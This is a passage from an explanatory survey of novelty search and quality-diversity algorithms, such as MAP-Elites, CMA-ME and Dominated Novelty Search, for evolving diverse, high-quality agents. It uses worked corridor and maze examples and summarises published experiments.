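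The researchers divided the behaviour space into 625 regions and measured how evenly each method covered them, leaving out regions that no method reached. They repeated the measurement using only regions where at least one method had produced a reasonably good agent. To make the fitness scores comparable, they ran a final tournament against the best opponents from every method. Each value in the table is an average over 30 runs, and higher is better.

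| How the researchers selected both species | Coverage of all regions, predators / prey | Coverage of good regions, predators / prey | Best fitness, predators / prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 0.42 / 0.37 | 0.49 / 0.46 | 0.88 / 0.50 |
| Novelty | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.87 / 0.37 |
| Novelty, if fitness is above the median | 0.59 / 0.53 | 0.70 / 0.59 | 0.91 / 0.48 |

Searching for novelty alone explored most widely but produced clearly worse prey than searching for fitness. For predators, requiring above-median fitness raised coverage of the good regions from 0.62 to 0.70, although overall coverage fell. For prey, this requirement barely changed coverage of the good regions but recovered most of the lost performance.

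Strong opponents had a similar effect to the median rule. When the researchers selected only the prey for novelty and let the predators evolve by fitness, the prey's coverage of good regions rose from 0.60 to 0.70, and their best fitness rose from 0.37 to 0.46. The prey still got no direct reward for escaping, but they now faced predators that had evolved to catch them.

*Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) found a related pattern when robots had to share a resource. Novelty search explored more evenly than fitness-based evolution with every descriptor. The version with no bias towards particular measurements explored most evenly, but it spent considerable effort far from the highest-scoring region.

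### The defence of novelty search

The predator-prey results also show that selection by fitness can lose successful strategies. In 23 of 30 runs, fitness-based evolution converged on predators that drive forward at full speed until they see the prey and then chase it. Only one run explored two other strategies that were about as successful. In one, the predator waits at a wall and rushes out when the prey comes near, and in the other, it stays almost still and turns to face the prey until the prey is close. An engineer testing an escape policy would want to test it against these predators, and novelty search was much better at finding them.

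Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search can find such agents because it ignores performance. They treat novelty as a proxy for stepping stones, the intermediate agents from which a search can reach a good one. To be novel, maze robots eventually had to avoid walls, and a walking robot eventually has to stay upright for longer. They similarly argue that natural evolution would be unlikely to produce complex animals if it simply maximised reproduction, because complex animals reproduce more slowly than single-celled organisms.

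This is a good defence of using novelty to explore. An agent that performs badly today may have descendants that perform well, and discarding it early can prevent the search from finding them. The argument gives less support for choosing a final panel by novelty alone, because a fixed pool has no later generations that could recover B if the engineer leaves it out.

### Setting a minimum standard

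Lehman and Stanley themselves proposed one of the first fixes, minimal-criteria novelty search, in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010). In this method, a policy must meet a basic standard before it can reproduce. They again modelled it on natural evolution, where organisms live in many different ways but all have to survive and reproduce. In two maze experiments, the method found solutions more consistently than either fitness-based search or novelty search without a standard.

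A minimum quality standard removes bad agents, but a barely adequate agent can still displace the best one because quality doesn't count above the standard. Suppose the engineer rejects every corridor agent with a quality below 0.25, which removes C and F. With k = 2, the novelty scores of the remaining agents are 0.40 for E, 0.275 for D, 0.20 for A and 0.175 for B. If the panel has room for three, B is left out again. Raising the standard to 0.50 would keep B, but then only B and E would remain.

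Choosing the standard also takes knowledge of the task. Gomes and colleagues note that a demanding standard can rule out useful kinds of solution, and that if no policy in the first generation meets it, the search is effectively random. The experimenter may then have to evolve a suitable starting policy by other means. Even then, a strict standard can waste many evaluations, because most small changes to an acceptable policy produce one that fails the standard.

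Requiring even a low minimum fitness can greatly reduce variety. *Say "Sul Sul!" to SimSim, A Sims-Inspired Platform for Sandbox Game AI* (2020) tested this by generating houses for a simulated game world. With no minimum, novelty search ended with an average of 181 novel houses, but the average fitness of its population was 0.033. Requiring a fitness of either 0.1 or 0.2 cut the number to about 62, while average fitness rose slowly over the generations. Because the population without a minimum averaged 0.033, at most a third of it can have reached 0.1, so much of the lost variety was probably in poor houses.

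Progressive minimal-criteria novelty search raises its standard as the population improves, so it doesn't need a fixed one. The median rule in the predator-prey study is one version. Because the standard depends on fitness, a deceptive fitness score can make it exclude promising agents. In the hard maze, a robot at the start of the real route may be far from the goal and fall below the median, while robots stuck in the dead end meet the standard. When Gomes and colleagues tried the median rule on their six mazes, it did better than pure novelty search in two of the less deceptive mazes but worse in two highly deceptive ones.

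### Adding novelty and fitness together

Another repair gives each agent a combined score:

score(x) = (1 − p) × fitness(x) + p × novelty(x)

The search first rescales both quantities to run from 0 to 1 across the current population. The weight p sets how much novelty counts. With equal weights, corridor agent E scores 0.53, B and F score 0.50 each, and the other three score 0.18 or less, so B now qualifies for the panel by a wide margin.

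Cuccu and Gomez introduced the weighted sum of novelty and fitness in 2011, using a deceptive task in which a robot pushes a box. The task allowed many more behaviours than the usual mazes, and selecting for novelty alone worked no better than selecting for fitness. Gomes and colleagues report that the weighted sum outperformed both.

The best weight may depend on the task. In the six-maze study, equal weights for novelty and fitness worked significantly better than giving novelty 75 per cent, which offered little benefit over pure novelty search. A method based on Pareto dominance, which needs no weight, did as well as equal weights. It treats novelty and fitness as separate objectives and prefers an agent that is at least as good as another on both and better on one. This method explored more evenly than the weighted sum and only slightly less evenly than pure novelty search.

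Both methods can still reduce diversity in a way that is hard to foresee. Meyerson and Miikkulainen give an example with four agents on a line, where the search must delete one. In this example, k = 2, the archive is empty, and novelty and fitness have equal weight.

| Agent | Position | Fitness | Combined score, Z at 21 | Combined score, Z at 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.417 |
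| X | 10 | 11 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Y | 11 | 10 | 0.455 | 0.496 |
| Z | 21 or 22 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

With Z at 21, the search deletes Y, which is nearly a duplicate of X. The distances between the survivors, at 0, 10 and 21, add up to 42, although the paper gives the total as 41. If Z moves one step outwards, to 22, its novelty score rises from 10.5 to 11.5, which becomes the new maximum. W's novelty is still 10.5, but rescaling against the new maximum lowers its value, and W now has the lowest combined score. The search deletes W and keeps the near-duplicates X and Y. The distances between the survivors, at 10, 11 and 22, add up to 24.

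An agent at one end of the line became slightly more novel, and the search lost the only agent at the other end. Meyerson and Miikkulainen call this "spooky action at a distance". Pareto dominance gives the same result. With Z at 22, Z dominates W because they have equal fitness and Z is more novel. Y is no longer dominated because it has become slightly more novel than X. The example proves that the effect is possible, but Meyerson and Miikkulainen leave open how much it matters in practice. In the six mazes, at least, combining novelty and fitness helped far more than it hurt.

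Paolo and colleagues' algorithm, SERENE, keeps novelty and reward separate by alternating between two kinds of search. Novelty search explores without regard to reward, and whenever it finds a policy that earns some, a local search tries to improve that policy. SERENE stores novel policies in one archive and rewarded ones in another, so a good policy doesn't have to be novel to be kept. If the exploration never finds a reward, SERENE behaves exactly like novelty search.

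Meyerson and Miikkulainen instead compare agents in pairs. One agent eliminates another if its advantage in quality is at least w times the distance between their behaviours, where w is a chosen weight. With w = 3, B eliminates A, because its advantage in quality is 0.60 and the weighted distance is only 0.15. All the other corridor agents survive. With w = 1, only B and E are left. B survives whatever the weight, since no agent has a higher quality. One agent moving away from another can't cause the other to be eliminated, so Z's step outwards could not have removed W.

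The weight w still has to suit the scale of the descriptor. Meyerson and Miikkulainen tested the method on a function designed to reward searches that keep several good solutions at once. When they stretched one dimension of the behaviour space a hundredfold, their method's best fitness averaged 22.4, compared with 6.5 for novelty search. With a ten-thousandfold stretch, the averages were 9.6 and 9.4. A version that adjusted w during the run did better, averaging 15.7.

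MAP-Elites removes the weight by dividing behaviour space into cells. In Meyerson and Miikkulainen's terms, it sets the distance between two agents to zero if they share a cell and to infinity if they don't, so each agent competes only with others in its own cell.

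## How do quality-diversity algorithms keep the best agent of each kind?

QD algorithms make agents compete on quality only with agents that behave alike. In the corridor example, B has to beat its neighbour A, while F can stay with a quality of 0.10 as long as no better agent stops at its end of the corridor. The main design choice is how to decide which agents count as alike.

### Competition among neighbours

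Novelty search with local competition, which Lehman and Stanley used to evolve their simulated creatures, gives each agent a novelty score and a local competition score, which is the proportion of its k nearest neighbours in behaviour space that have lower fitness. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, explain the case for local comparison with the analogy of a speed contest between bacteria and bears, which does nothing to produce the fastest bacterium.

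With k = 2, the corridor agents score as follows.

| Agent | Quality | Novelty | Local competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.175 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.15 | 1 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.25 | 1 |
| F | 0.10 | 0.375 | 0 |

The algorithm ranks agents by Pareto dominance. E and F come first, because no other agent is at least as good as either of them on both scores. With E and F set aside, A and B come next for the same reason. A panel of four therefore consists of E, F, A and B. It again includes the best agent, but it also includes that agent's near-duplicate, A, and has no agent from the middle of the corridor.

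Mouret and Clune find this search hard to predict. It scores each agent against its neighbours but then compares those scores across the whole population, so an agent that slightly outperforms its neighbours gets few offspring while others outperform theirs by more. Early in a run, an agent's nearest neighbours may also behave quite differently from it, so it isn't competing with similar agents as intended.

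### MAP-Elites step by step

MAP-Elites replaces neighbours with fixed cells. The experimenter first chooses a quality score and a descriptor, then divides each descriptor dimension into intervals. Every combination of intervals is a cell. In its default form, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Generate a number of random policies, run each one, and record its quality and descriptor.
2. Put each policy in the cell that contains its descriptor. If several fall in one cell, keep only the best.
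3. Pick a filled cell at random, with equal probability for each, and copy its elite with small random changes, sometimes combining it with another elite.
4. Run the offspring and record its quality and descriptor.
5. If the offspring's cell is empty, or its occupant has lower quality, put the offspring there and discard the occupant. Otherwise discard the offspring.
6. Return to step 3 until the computing budget runs out.

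The archive is also the population, so the algorithm needs no novelty score, neighbour count k or admission threshold. The program checks only one cell to decide whether to keep an offspring, however large the archive is.

Four equal cells sort the corridor agents like this.

| Cell | Agents | Elite | Quality of elite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | A, B | B | 0.90 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | C, D | D | 0.25 |
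| 0.50 to 0.75 | E | E | 0.60 |
| 0.75 to 1 | F | F | 0.10 |

Coverage, the fraction of cells filled, is 4/4. The QD-score, the sum of the elites' qualities, is 0.90 + 0.25 + 0.60 + 0.10 = 1.85. The farthest-first panel of A, F, D and E also fills all four cells, but its QD-score is lower, at 1.25, only because it has A in place of B. The local competition panel of E, F, A and B fills three cells and has a QD-score of 1.60, because A and B share a cell and only the better one counts.

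The number of cells changes which agents survive.

| Number of cells | Elites | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 1/1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | B, E | 2/2 | 1.50 |
| 4 | B, D, E, F | 4/4 | 1.85 |
| 8 | A, B, D, E, F | 5/8 | 2.15 |
| 20 | all six | 6/20 | 2.35 |

With one cell, MAP-Elites is an ordinary search for the best agent. With twenty cells, no two agents share a cell, so none compete and even C stays. With eight cells, a boundary at 0.125 separates A from B, while C and D, which are just as close together, still compete. A finer grid also raises the QD-score for the same six agents, so QD-scores from different grids are not comparable.

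### Does MAP-Elites find better agents?

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that took an eight-pixel image as input and had to detect whether its left and right halves both contained an object. A network's quality was the percentage of the 256 possible images it classified correctly. The descriptor had two numbers, the network's total connection cost and its modularity, and the grid had 512 × 512 cells. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites had better coverage than random sampling, an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, and novelty search with local competition. Its elites also came closer to the best networks known for their cells. MAP-Elites even found the best single network, which was the ordinary algorithm's only goal. Mouret and Clune suspect that the ordinary algorithm fell short because the task is deceptive.

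Tracing the elites' ancestry gave a likely reason for this success. Most elites had parents from the same part of the map, but over many generations their lineages passed through very different regions. The best network of one kind can therefore have descendants that become the best of another, which a separate search within each cell would not allow. Mouret and Clune describe all their experiments as preliminary.

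Later evidence on mazes was less favourable. *Quality Diversity* used a maze with many routes to the goal and 1,024 cells, each of which could in principle hold a robot that solved it, for a maximum QD-score of 1,024,000. Most of the 20 MAP-Elites runs scored above 950,000, but three finished at about 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000. These three runs filled every cell, but many cells held robots that drove around inside the main dead end, so keeping the best agent found in each cell doesn't guarantee that the search finds a good one. Novelty search with local competition was among the best methods in that maze, and also in the hardest maze when the descriptor was the robot's final position.

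### Descriptors with many dimensions

A grid with ten intervals per dimension has a hundred cells in two dimensions and a million in six. If the search is limited to 100,000 evaluations, at least nine in ten of the million cells will stay empty, and an offspring that reaches an empty cell is kept whatever its quality. There is then almost no competition, as with the twenty cells in the corridor.

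Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016), in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*, let the experimenter set the number of cells directly. Their program scatters that many centres over the behaviour space, along with many more random points. It assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats until the centres are well spread. Each cell, called a Voronoi region, is the part of the space closer to one centre than to any other. The rest of MAP-Elites stays the same.

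This keeps the number of cells manageable, but *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) points out that each cell becomes very wide. If a thousand equal cells divide a cube with sides of length 1, each cell has the volume of a cube with sides of 0.1 in three dimensions and 0.79 in thirty. A small mutation will rarely move an offspring out of a cell that wide, so the search has trouble reaching new cells.

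Many cells may also be impossible to fill. *Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) describes a maze robot by 60 numbers, the coordinates of 30 positions along its path. Most combinations of those numbers would require the robot to jump across the maze between one position and the next. Voronoi regions have the same problem when the program spreads their centres over the whole space, including the parts no robot can reach.

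### Producing better offspring

Plain MAP-Elites mutates every elite with the same kind of random noise and does not use past results to adjust its mutations. Suppose a descriptor is the average of 100 parameters that each lie between 0 and 1. About 96 per cent of random solutions have an average within 0.06 of the middle, because high and low values cancel out. Mutations mostly cancel out too, so the search can reach averages near 0 or 1 only after many parameters have moved in the same direction.

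Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2019), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space*, adapt the direction of mutation with CMA-ES, an established optimisation method. It draws a batch of solutions from a normal distribution, then shifts and stretches the distribution in the directions that produced the best ones. Their algorithm, CMA-ME, runs several of these searches at once on a shared MAP-Elites grid. One type of search scores each offspring x by how much it improves the grid:

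Δ(x) = f(x), if the cell was empty

Δ(x) = f(x) − f(current elite), if x beats the elite

CMA-ME discards offspring that neither fill an empty cell nor beat an elite. It ranks those that filled empty cells above those that beat an elite, orders each group by Δ, and moves its search distribution towards the highest-ranked offspring. If no offspring in a batch improves the grid, the search restarts from a randomly chosen elite. In the card game Hearthstone, CMA-ME more than doubled the QD-score of MAP-Elites and found strategies that won 15 per cent more games.

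This ranking always puts a new cell ahead of an improvement, however poor the agent in the new cell is. CMA-MAE, a later version, replaces the elite's quality with a threshold t that rises more slowly. As *Training Diverse High-Dimensional Controllers by Scaling Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022) sets out the rule, a cell accepts x if f(x) is greater than t, and then updates the threshold:

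t ← (1 − α)t + αf(x)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 1, the threshold t equals the quality of the last accepted agent, as in MAP-Elites. With α = 0, t never rises, so the search keeps rewarding high quality even in cells it has already filled. Suppose α = 0.1 and t starts at 0. When B arrives with a quality of 0.90, t rises to 0.09. A is then accepted too, with a quality of only 0.30, and t rises to 0.111. The program has to save the best agent separately, because the cell may now hold a worse one.

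The right α depends on the grid, since each cell in a finer grid receives fewer agents. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022) derives the conversion α₂ = 1 − (1 − α₁)^r, where r is the new grid's cell count divided by the old grid's. An α of 0.1 becomes about 0.34 on a grid with four times as many cells.

Standard CMA-ES tracks how every pair of parameters varies together, which takes about 16 million numbers for a modest network of 5,702 weights. Colas, Madhavan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution*, observe that QD algorithms had seemed limited to controllers much smaller than modern neural networks. Their method estimates a good direction for each change by testing many slightly altered copies of a network. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, report that this method uses 10,030 evaluations per offspring.

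PGA-MAP-Elites finds its directions more efficiently by reusing data from runs that the search already needs. *Diversity Policy Gradient for Sample Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) describes how it works. The program stores every step the policies take and uses this data to train a critic, a network that estimates how much reward an action will lead to. For half of the offspring, it changes the weights in the direction that should raise the critic's estimate, which is called a policy gradient. The other half come from ordinary mutation. According to the overview in *Structure-Conditioned Actor-Critic Branches for Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), later methods also use critics to steer policies towards chosen or neglected behaviours. The method introduced in that paper gives each candidate policy a separate critic.

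### Archives without a grid

Dominated Novelty Search has no cells. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues score each agent only against agents of higher quality:

score(x) = average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours among the agents that are better than x

An agent's score is infinite if no other agent is better. After each generation, the algorithm pools the population with its offspring and keeps a fixed number of the highest scorers. An agent therefore survives by being better than nearby agents or by being far from any better agent. The corridor agents score as follows.

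| Agent | Better agents | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, E | 0.05 | 0.325 |
| B | none | infinite | infinite |
| C | A, B, D, E | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| D | A, B, E | 0.25 | 0.275 |
| E | B | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| F | all five | 0.25 | 0.375 |

With k = 1, the top four are B, D, E and F, the same as with four MAP-Elites cells. With k = 2, A replaces D because A's average includes E, which is 0.60 away, as well as B, the only better agent nearby. The effect should be smaller in a large population, where a poor agent close to a good one will usually have several better neighbours close by.

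The researchers compared Dominated Novelty Search with MAP-Elites over 10 runs per task, placing every final population on a fresh random grid to measure both methods the same way. Dominated Novelty Search had higher coverage and QD-scores with a two-legged walking robot and with a four-legged robot among obstacles, where many cells are unreachable. The two did about equally well on an open floor, which suits a square grid. When the descriptor was a set of positions along a maze robot's path, Dominated Novelty Search did better with every number of positions tested. It also works with descriptors that a network learns during the search, because users don't have to know the descriptors' range in advance.

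Hedayatian and Nikolaidis remove the cells from the QD-score itself. They treat each agent as a lamp whose brightness is its quality and whose light fades with distance. The value at a point b in behaviour space comes from the agent that lights it most strongly:

v(b) = the largest value of fₙ × exp(−‖b − bₙ‖² / 2σ²) over all agents n

Here fₙ and bₙ are an agent's quality and descriptor, and σ sets how far from bₙ the agent's effect on v extends. The Soft QD Score is the total of v over the whole space. As σ shrinks towards zero, the score approaches the ordinary QD-score on a very fine grid, apart from a constant factor.

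This total is hard to compute, so their algorithm, SQUAD, maximises an approximation:

sum of all fₙ − sum over all pairs of √(fᵢfⱼ) × exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / γ²)

The first part rewards quality, and the second penalises pairs that behave alike, most heavily when both are good. The constant γ sets the distance at which two agents stop counting as alike. With γ = 0.1, adding A to a set that already contains B adds 0.30 for quality and subtracts 0.40 for similarity, so the total falls by 0.10. The approximation causes this fall, because the exact Soft QD Score never falls when an agent is added.

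SQUAD keeps a fixed number of solutions and adjusts all of them by gradient ascent, which improves each one while pushing similar ones apart. This requires calculating how a small change in a solution's parameters changes its quality and descriptor. That is possible for images from a neural network, one of SQUAD's test cases, but not for a game that only reports a final score. MAP-Elites and Dominated Novelty Search don't need this calculation.

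### Which offspring stay in the archive

Most of these algorithms choose parents uniformly at random. This seems wasteful when some parents' offspring soon disappear, and Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) tested whether a search can do better in *From Admission to Retention*. They ran Dominated Novelty Search on a simulated arm and two walking robots for 10,000 generations, with 256 offspring per generation. For every parent, they recorded properties that are available before it has any offspring, such as its fitness. They then checked which offspring entered the archive and which were still there 1,000 generations later.

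Several properties of a parent predicted its offspring's entry into the archive and their survival there in opposite directions. The clearest was lineage depth, the number of reproductive steps back to a random founder. Parents with longer lineages had fewer offspring that entered the archive but more that lasted. The link to survival was stronger in larger archives, where members face replacement less often. For one of the walking robots, with an archive of 4,096 places, a parent whose offspring lasted had a deeper lineage than a parent whose offspring didn't in about 70 per cent of comparisons.

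Favouring such parents did not improve the search. On the same robot, with an archive of 1,024, the researchers made the deepest lineage about seven times as likely to reproduce as the shallowest, and the QD-score was 3.130 million, against 3.156 million for uniform selection. Favouring shallow lineages instead gave 3.125 million, and all the differences were within the normal variation between runs. Fitness also predicted survival, but a moderate preference for fit parents changed nothing. A very strong preference cut the QD-score by 64 per cent in the largest archive, where coverage fell from almost 100 per cent to 52 per cent, although the best agent was about as good as before.

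A property can be common among parents in productive regions without causing their success, and giving those parents more offspring leaves fewer evaluations for other regions. The experiments covered only one algorithm, one kind of mutation, three tasks and two selection rules, fitness and lineage depth.

### Lucky evaluations

MAP-Elites normally runs each policy once and keeps an elite until another policy scores higher. If chance affects the score, a lucky run can keep a mediocre agent in place for the rest of the search. Suppose random variation has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the search tries a thousand near-copies of an agent whose true quality is 0.5. The luckiest will score about 0.82. A new agent with a true quality of 0.7 then has only about a one in ten chance of beating that score in a single run.

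Luck can also put an agent in the wrong cell. Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Extract-QD Framework*, give the example of a robot that walks on four legs while a faulty sensor records only three. Its gait becomes the elite for three-legged walking, and real three-legged gaits can't displace it because they are slower.

To measure the effect of lucky results, Flageat and Cully ran each elite another 512 times and rebuilt the archive from the median results. They call the total quality of this rebuilt archive the corrected QD-score. With a two-legged robot that started each run in a slightly different position, MAP-Elites had a lower corrected score than a version that only added random policies to the grid and never bred from its elites. Breeding produces many similar policies, and each one has another chance of getting a lucky result.

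Running every newcomer several times and averaging the results reduces random error. Averaging 32 runs cuts the error by a factor of nearly six, but a budget of 1,024 evaluations per generation then allows only 32 offspring instead of 1,024. Flageat and Cully found that sampling every newcomer repeatedly gave smaller archives on their harder tasks. They suspect that it rejects inconsistent early policies whose descendants might have learned to walk reliably.

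Re-evaluating the archive worked better. In each generation, the method empties the archive, runs every member once more, updates that member's averages and returns it to the cell where it now belongs. Each cell also keeps reserves in case its elite moves to another cell. This method and a close variant did best on the hardest task, which used a four-legged robot, but they need at least one evaluation per archive member in every generation.

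Flageat and colleagues reduced that computation with an algorithm called Extract-ME. It uses a quarter of each generation's evaluations to re-test randomly chosen archive members and the rest to test new offspring. Each cell holds up to eight candidates, and the algorithm is more likely to re-test those that rank higher in their cell. Over 10 runs per task, Extract-ME at least matched the best existing method on every task and beat all existing methods on the four-legged robot. The same change improved PGA-MAP-Elites on all three tasks they tried, with 96 new offspring and 32 re-evaluations per generation instead of 128 new offspring.

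An agent with a good average score can still behave differently from run to run. Flageat and Cully note that plain MAP-Elites tends to favour such agents, because they land in several cells and so have more chances to survive. The Extract-ME experiments did not address this problem. An engineer who takes test partners from an archive should therefore first run each one several times and check its behaviour as well as its score.

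### Two good agents in one cell

Suppose a seventh agent, H, stops at 0.20 and has a quality of 0.85. The four-cell grid discards H because B is in the same cell and has higher quality, but it keeps F, which has a quality of 0.10. If H reaches its stopping point by a different strategy, the archive has lost the second-best agent in the pool and a strategy that no other member uses.

Using eight cells doesn't help, because B and H still share one. Using twenty keeps H, but also keeps A and C. Dominated Novelty Search with k = 2 gives H a score of 0.05, the lowest of the seven agents, because B is the only agent better than H and is right next to it. Adding H also cuts A's score from 0.325 to 0.075, so a more crowded pool does remove A. The SQUAD objective gives H partial credit. With γ = 0.1, adding H to the four elites B, D, E and F raises the total by about 0.17.

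Each cell can also hold more than one agent. *Quality Diversity* tested a version of MAP-Elites with a second place in each cell. An offspring worse than the elite had a 30 per cent chance of taking that place. With final position as the descriptor, this version got significantly further through both hard mazes than the standard one. But the second place held a random weaker agent, which may be useless as a tester even though it is useful as a possible ancestor. Extract-ME ranks its eight candidates by quality, so H would probably be among them, but it returns only the top one. Someone who wants H would have to save the others too, or add a measurement to the descriptor that separates H from B.

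### What the QD-score hides

The QD-score combines quality and coverage in one number, so an archive of ninety elites with a quality of 0.2 each scores 18, the same as an archive of twenty elites with a quality of 0.9 each. For testing a game-playing agent, the first archive contains ninety weak opponents and the second twenty strong ones. AIhub's *Benchmarking quality-diversity algorithms on neuroevolution for reinforcement learning* (2022), a summary by researchers at Imperial College London, recommends plotting an archive profile instead, a curve that shows how many elites exceed each level of quality. In the four-cell corridor, four elites exceed 0.05, three exceed 0.2, two exceed 0.5 and one exceeds 0.8. The area under the whole curve equals the QD-score, which is 1.85 here.

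The QD-score also depends on where the quality scale starts. When quality can be negative, researchers usually add a constant to every elite's quality, because otherwise filling an empty cell could lower the total. Adding 1 to each corridor agent's quality raises the score of MAP-Elites from 1.85 to 5.85 and that of the farthest-first panel from 1.25 to 5.25, which cuts MAP-Elites' lead from 48 per cent to 11 per cent. If the constant is large enough, quality has almost no effect and the score mostly measures coverage. On the simulated arm in Calamita and colleagues' study, the QD-score matched coverage to within one part in ten million.

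Vassiliades and colleagues rejected coverage and QD-score for their own comparisons, partly because neither measures whether an archive contains the differences that matter for the task. They proposed testing an archive in conditions that did not occur during the search. They made 16 versions of a maze with many routes, blocking openings so that only one route remained in each, then ran the stored policies and recorded how close the best one got to the goal. For a six-legged walking robot, they removed a leg and looked for a stored gait that still worked. An archive can have every cell filled and still fail these tests if its descriptor does not distinguish between different routes or gaits.

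## Who decides which differences in behaviour count?

The experimenter usually decides by choosing a descriptor before the search begins. Agents that are duplicates under one descriptor can be far apart under another, so this choice limits what the search can find.

### One maze robot, three descriptors

Suppose a simplified maze robot runs for ten steps on a floor of square tiles. At each step it moves forward one tile (F), turns left (L) or right (R) on the spot, or waits (W). Three robots start on the same tile, facing north, and act as follows:

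- P: F F L F F R F F L F
- Q: L F F F R F F F F W
- V: W F F L F F R F F L

P and Q reach the same tile by different routes. V copies P one step late, so it finishes one tile short. Two more robots, S and T, never leave the start. S waits for all ten steps, and T turns left ten times.

| Pair | Distance between end points | Average distance along the path | Steps with different actions |
|---|---|---|---|
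| P and Q | 0 | 1.6 | 6 of 10 |
| P and V | 1 | 0.7 | 7 of 10 |
| S and T | 0 | 0 | 10 of 10 |

If the descriptor is the end point, P and Q are duplicates, and so are S and T. Using the path separates P from Q, but S and T are still duplicates. Using the action sequence separates all five robots, but Q then counts as more similar to P than V does, even though V follows P's route. A search for new action sequences could fill its archive with robots that hesitate at different moments.

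Every agent produces a sequence of actions, so an experimenter can use these sequences to compare agents without understanding the task. According to *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics*, such generic descriptors create very large behaviour spaces that have little to do with the task, and they are hard for people to interpret. Most of the hand-made descriptors the paper lists from earlier robot experiments are short and describe final states, averages over a run or distances between objects.

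### Which agents should share a descriptor?

Once novelty search has found one agent, it gives little credit to others with the same descriptor. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, argue that this is harmless only if those agents have similar prospects. They measure prospects by descendant fitness probability, the chance that an agent x will have a descendant of fitness f after K generations of mutation:

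D(x, f, K) = the sum of P(x → y in K generations) over all y with fitness f

The search wastes effort when it explores from two agents with different descriptors but the same prospects, and it may ignore the more promising of two agents that share a descriptor.

Kistemaker and Whiteson tested how including irrelevant behaviour in the descriptor affects the search, using an artificial problem with 70 runs per setting. Each candidate solution consisted of four points on a 100 × 100 grid, all starting in one corner. The goal was to move the first point to the opposite corner, and the other three had no effect. When the descriptor included all four points, 29 of the 70 runs failed within two million evaluations. When it included only the first point, the search needed 63,440 evaluations on average.

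The researchers then folded the grid along the line from start to goal, so that mirror-image points shared a descriptor. Such points offer the same chance of reaching the goal, and the average fell to 27,427 evaluations. Folding along the other diagonal produced a behaviour space of the same size, but the start and goal then shared a descriptor, and only 6 of the 70 runs succeeded.

Merging neighbouring points into larger cells never helped, because novelty search already treated those points as similar. Merging slowed the search once the cells became wider than the largest mutation, because the search then had to move at random inside a cell before it could leave.

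The maze results were more mixed. Kistemaker and Whiteson compared two measures of a robot's behaviour: its final position and eight positions along its path. Final position worked better in the medium maze, and the two worked equally well in the hard maze, where the earlier positions largely predicted the last one. The eight positions worked better in a star-shaped maze with many narrow corridors. Many robots got stuck in those corridors with almost the same end point but different paths, and the researchers suspect that the paths affected what the robots' descendants could do.

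Nobody can compute descendant fitness probability for a realistic task, because that requires knowing the fitness of every possible descendant. Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that finding a good descriptor may be as hard as solving the original problem. Their criterion also concerns how quickly a search reaches one goal, which is not what a tester needs. In a cooperative game, a partner that always passes on the left and one that always passes on the right may have the same descendant fitness probability. A tester should keep both, because a target system trained only with the first may still fail with the second.

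### Descriptors that don't lead towards quality

*Quality Diversity* calls a descriptor aligned with quality if searching for new behaviours also tends to produce better ones. With an aligned descriptor, each value corresponds to a narrow range of fitness, and the best fitness changes little between neighbouring values. A maze robot's final position has both properties. The study compared it with an unaligned descriptor that splits each run into fifths and records whether the robot mostly faced north, east, south or west in each fifth. This gives 4⁵ = 1,024 patterns, and a robot can produce all of them without reaching the goal.

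The researchers ran each method 20 times in an easy maze and two much harder ones. In both harder mazes, every search that used direction alone made less progress towards the goal than ordinary selection by fitness, while every search that used final position made more. In the hardest maze, only one direction-based method found any solutions, with two in its 20 runs.

The study then scored every method on the direction grid, as if an experimenter wanted good robots with varied patterns of movement. In the easy maze, the best direction-based searches did well. In the hardest maze, searches by final position filled the direction grid with better robots than searches by direction did. An experimenter who wants variety in one descriptor may therefore get better results by using a different descriptor to guide the search.

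*Quality Diversity* addresses this by using both descriptors at once. One version of novelty search ranks robots by Pareto dominance on three scores: novelty of final position, novelty of direction pattern, and success relative to robots with similar direction patterns. It was among the best methods in all three mazes. In the hardest, it tied with a search that used final position alone, but reached high scores much sooner. The methods that combined descriptors produced more variety there, but did not get as far through the maze as the best searches by final position.

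With two descriptors, MAP-Elites can keep a separate grid for each, draw equal numbers of parents from both grids and offer every offspring to both. Two grids of 1,024 cells have 2,048 in total, but joining the descriptors into one longer list would require a single grid of 1,048,576 cells to cover every combination.

### Why long descriptors weaken distance

A long descriptor can weaken novelty search too, even though there is no grid to fill. The novelty score depends on some policies having much closer neighbours than others, and the earlier comparison between a square and a 512-dimensional cube showed that this contrast fades as dimensions are added. It fades because a squared distance is the sum of one squared difference per dimension. If the dimensions are independent, the average of that sum grows in proportion to their number, but its standard deviation grows only with the square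 root of that number, so distances vary less relative to their average.

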